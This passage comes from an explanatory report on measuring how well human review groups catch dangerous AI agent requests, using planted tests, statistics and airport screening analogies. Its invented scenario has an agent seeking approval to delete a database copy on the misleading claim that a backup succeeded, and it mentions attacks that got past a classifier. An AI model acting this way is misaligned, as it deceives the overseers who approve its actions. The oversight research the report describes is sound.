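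Screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items, less than their average score on the artificial threats. Scores on artificial threats therefore overstate how many real threats screeners would find, but an airport can still use them to compare screeners or follow a trend. The average score also rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored pictures, and the data are not enough to tell which.

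Some artificial threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed images from a large European airport to 83 of its screeners. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the other items, which made it easier to find. By their estimate, removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out the simplest bags had a much larger effect, lowering detection by about 10 percentage points. This suggests that when testing the review of approval requests, an obvious danger may distort the results more than slightly unnatural wording.

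Airports also hope that artificial threats will keep screeners alert, since real ones are so rare. Neither study measured whether they do.

### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) makes the closest proposal for AI. In a *reliance drill*, an investigator deliberately worsens an AI system's output to see whether a person follows it. The drill is meant to find people who accept AI advice on problems they would have solved better alone. A planted test doesn't show this by itself, because a reviewer who misses a danger may also have missed it without the agent. To test whether the agent made the difference, a company could give some reviewers the same facts without the agent's explanation and compare the results.

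Hunter and colleagues give the example of doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. The software would insert a small but important medical error in perhaps one email in a thousand and block that email from going out. Doctors could suspend the drills if they had something urgent to send. In nuclear command and control, where misleading an operator is too dangerous, Hunter and colleagues would run drills only in a training environment. A review group should likewise practise emergency approvals outside real outages.

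Hunter and colleagues also outline a trial, which they did not run, to test whether drills work. About 150 medical students would answer difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. If the drills worked, students who had them would follow less of the AI's bad advice than students who had only the AI, without rejecting more of its good advice.

Later experiments give only partial evidence on whether repeated planted tests make reviewers more careful. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers was in effect a large planted test, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so it can't show the effect of repetition. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* found more hidden defects after feedback, but they had also had more practice, which could explain the improvement. No known trial has given repeated planted tests to groups approving agents' actions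 and compared them with groups that had none.

*Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. The ICO lists these exercises as an option, not as one of the steps it expects organisations to take.

### How many tests are enough

A few tests give only a rough estimate of a group's catch rate. If a group catches 18 of 20 planted requests, its observed catch rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so the group may miss almost a third of such requests or almost none. If it catches 90 of 100, the interval narrows to about 82% to 95%.

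A group that misses nothing in *n* tests could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3/*n*, the same rough upper limit that applies to an agent with a harmless record. A group with a true miss rate of *m* has a (1 − *m*)ⁿ chance of getting through *n* tests without a miss, and this chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. After 30 perfect tests, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

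Comparing two shifts takes more tests still. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the catch rates by day and by night. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each shift needs roughly

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

tests. The last column of the table assumes one test a week on each shift.

| Catch rate by day | Catch rate by night | Tests needed on each shift | Time needed |
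|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | about 20 | 5 months |
| 90% | 70% | about 60 | 14 months |
| 90% | 80% | about 200 | 4 years |
| 90% | 85% | about 680 | 13 years |

Few teams could test even this often. If a group receives 10 requests a week and 3% of them are tests, it will see about 15 tests a year. A company can pool results from several groups or run extra tests in practice sessions, though reviewers may be more alert than usual in those sessions. Giving both shifts the same tests also helps, because neither gets harder ones.

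Scores for individuals have the same problem. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, required roughly 100 tests per screener while the average score stayed below 90%. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone's job, which required between 159 and 324 tests, depending on the period. Hofer and Schwaninger had already advised pooling data and using a large, representative set of threats in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005). At one test a week, a member of a review group would take at least three years to reach 159 tests.

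### Signals from everyday work

Everyday records can suggest where to look between tests, but each of these signals has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Signal | What it may show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Review time against complexity | Reviewers who spend as long on a simple request as on a complex one may be skimming | An expert can be quick, and a slow reviewer may be answering email |
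| Questions asked | Someone has noticed a gap in the evidence | A clear request may need no questions, and people can ask routine ones without thinking |
| Disagreement between separate verdicts | Reviewers are judging for themselves | Agreement may mean easy requests, copied answers or a shared blind spot |
| Approvals late in a shift | A rising approval rate may reflect tiredness or habituation | Later requests may be safer or more urgent |
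| Later reversals | Some approvals were mistakes | They reveal only harm that people notice and can undo |

In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, 12 regular users of AI described how they could stay busy without checking anything. One said that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if the user mostly gave answers such as "yes", "no" and "fix this". Short instructions were just as ambiguous, because they could come from a careless user or an efficient one. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart activity in their main experiment. They caution that such measures rarely have a single meaning, which gives employers little reason to collect them.

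Two independent reviewers who each refuse 5% of harmless requests will disagree about roughly one in ten of them. If they haven't disagreed once in 100 requests, they are probably refusing far fewer than 5% or copying each other. The company could then look at when each of them opened the evidence.

### Reviewing old decisions again

A fresh group can also check a random sample of past decisions. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) did this with 188 Los Angeles debt cases in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. The court had granted each claim without the debtor contesting it. Three law students independently checked each case against written legal requirements, and the majority decided whether each requirement was met.

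| What the new review found | Share of the 188 cases |
|---|---|
| A major defect that should have prevented the judgment | 4% |
| An inconsistency that should have reduced the amount | 10% |
| An error that the claimant should have corrected first | 32% |

Court staff spent an average of about four minutes on a case, by the researchers' estimate, while the students spent 14. The extra time may explain some of what the students found, but so may their detailed instructions. The students could also be wrong, and their agreement on some requirements was only moderate. The cases came from a court's ordinary work and did not involve approving AI agents' actions.

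The sample contained only judgments that the court had granted, so it couldn't reveal wrongful refusals. A review group should sample its refusals too. In the earlier example, rechecking group B's 30 refusals would show that 28 of the actions were harmless. The new reviewers should see the evidence available at the time, but not the original verdicts or what happened afterwards.

Random sampling works poorly for rare dangers. If one approved action in 1,000 was harmful, a sample of 100 would include a harmful one less than 10% of the time. The company can sample a larger share of irreversible actions, but it still needs planted tests to estimate how often reviewers miss rare dangers.

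Testing can also make reviewers too cautious. Suppose four requests in 1,000 are harmful, and a year of tests raises the share of harmful requests a group catches from 80% to 90%, but also raises the share of harmless requests it refuses from 5% to 15%. Per 1,000 requests, the group then catches 0.4 more harmful actions and blocks about 100 more harmless ones, or roughly 250 for each extra catch. If missing a harmful action is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the tests have made the review worse. The company should be able to detect this change by tracking how often reviewers refuse the harmless twins, and it can estimate the harm by recording how much work each refusal delays.

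### Objections to testing reviewers

Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could leave employees anxious that someone may trick them at any moment. This is a good reason to tell reviewers beforehand that tests happen, what the company records and who sees the results. Managers can receive the group's results while each reviewer's score goes only to that reviewer. The company loses little by keeping individual scores from managers, since it will rarely have enough tests to judge one person fairly.

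**Learning to spot tests.** Reviewers may learn to recognise tests by a favourite phrase or a made-up server name. To check for this, the company can ask an outsider to pick the tests out of a mix of real and test requests. It should also replace old tests and keep some that nobody in the group has seen. Anthropic used a similar safeguard for its classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tried a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks in this set that it had previously missed, which suggests it had not merely learned the examples.

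Targets for test results can distort behaviour. If reviewers get a bonus for catching tests, they can earn it by refusing everything. If managers need a high score, they may choose easy tests. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results, but a review group should avoid this and report catches and wrongful refusals together. Hunter and colleagues also warn that people may turn to unmonitored AI tools to get around the drills.

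The hardest objection to answer is that the tests may not resemble real dangers. People can write tests only for dangers they have thought of, and the airport results suggest that test scores run too high even for familiar dangers. A company should treat its score as a probable overestimate and use it mainly to compare results on the same kinds of test over time. A low score is more informative, because reviewers who miss planted dangers are unlikely to do better with subtler ones.

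### Deciding beforehand what a failure changes

A test is of little use if the company explains away every bad result. It should write down beforehand what counts as a failure and what will change. One possible rule is that a group fails if it misses three or more of 20 tests. Assuming the tests are independent, chance affects the result as follows:

| True catch rate | Chance that the group fails |
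|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 80% | 79% |
| 70% | 96% |

About a third of groups with a true catch rate of 90% would fail, so the first response should be easy to reverse. It should also fit the pattern of misses:

- *Misses increase with the number of requests.* The company sends people fewer requests, which let less danger through in the simulations by Turan.
- *Misses cluster late in shifts or at night.* The company shortens shifts or moves decisions to people who are awake. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise signs of fatigue.
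- *Everyone misses the same kind of danger.* The company changes the evidence on the screen or brings in reviewers with different knowledge.
- *Rested people with good evidence still miss it.* The company stops asking people to approve that kind of action. If the action is reversible, tested software can decide. If it is irreversible, the company blocks it or removes the agent's access.

When individual reviewers fail, Hunter and colleagues suggest starting with a simple warning and moving to training only if the problem continues. If many people fail, they recommend changing how the organisation works and, in an extreme case, removing the AI.

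### A test for the 02:40 team

In the invented example, the company builds a planted test around the unreliable backup job. Software picks a random night within the next two months when the replacement database engineer is on duty with the security engineer and the incident lead. The agent appears to ask for permission to delete an old copy of the customer database because "last night's backup succeeded". The copy named in the request is a decoy that no tool can delete. The newest backup is empty, which the database engineer can discover by opening it. The security engineer can see in the command log that the agent read only the job's success message, and the incident lead can check whether anyone needs the disk space. On another night, the group receives a harmless version of the request, in which somebody has restored and checked the newest backup.

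The group passes if it refuses the deletion, and the company notes separately whether anyone pointed out that the backup was empty. If all three approve, the company will not discipline anyone, but it will block deletions of database copies until the approval screen shows when somebody last restored a backup. One pass would prove little, because even a group that catches only one such request in five could pass once.
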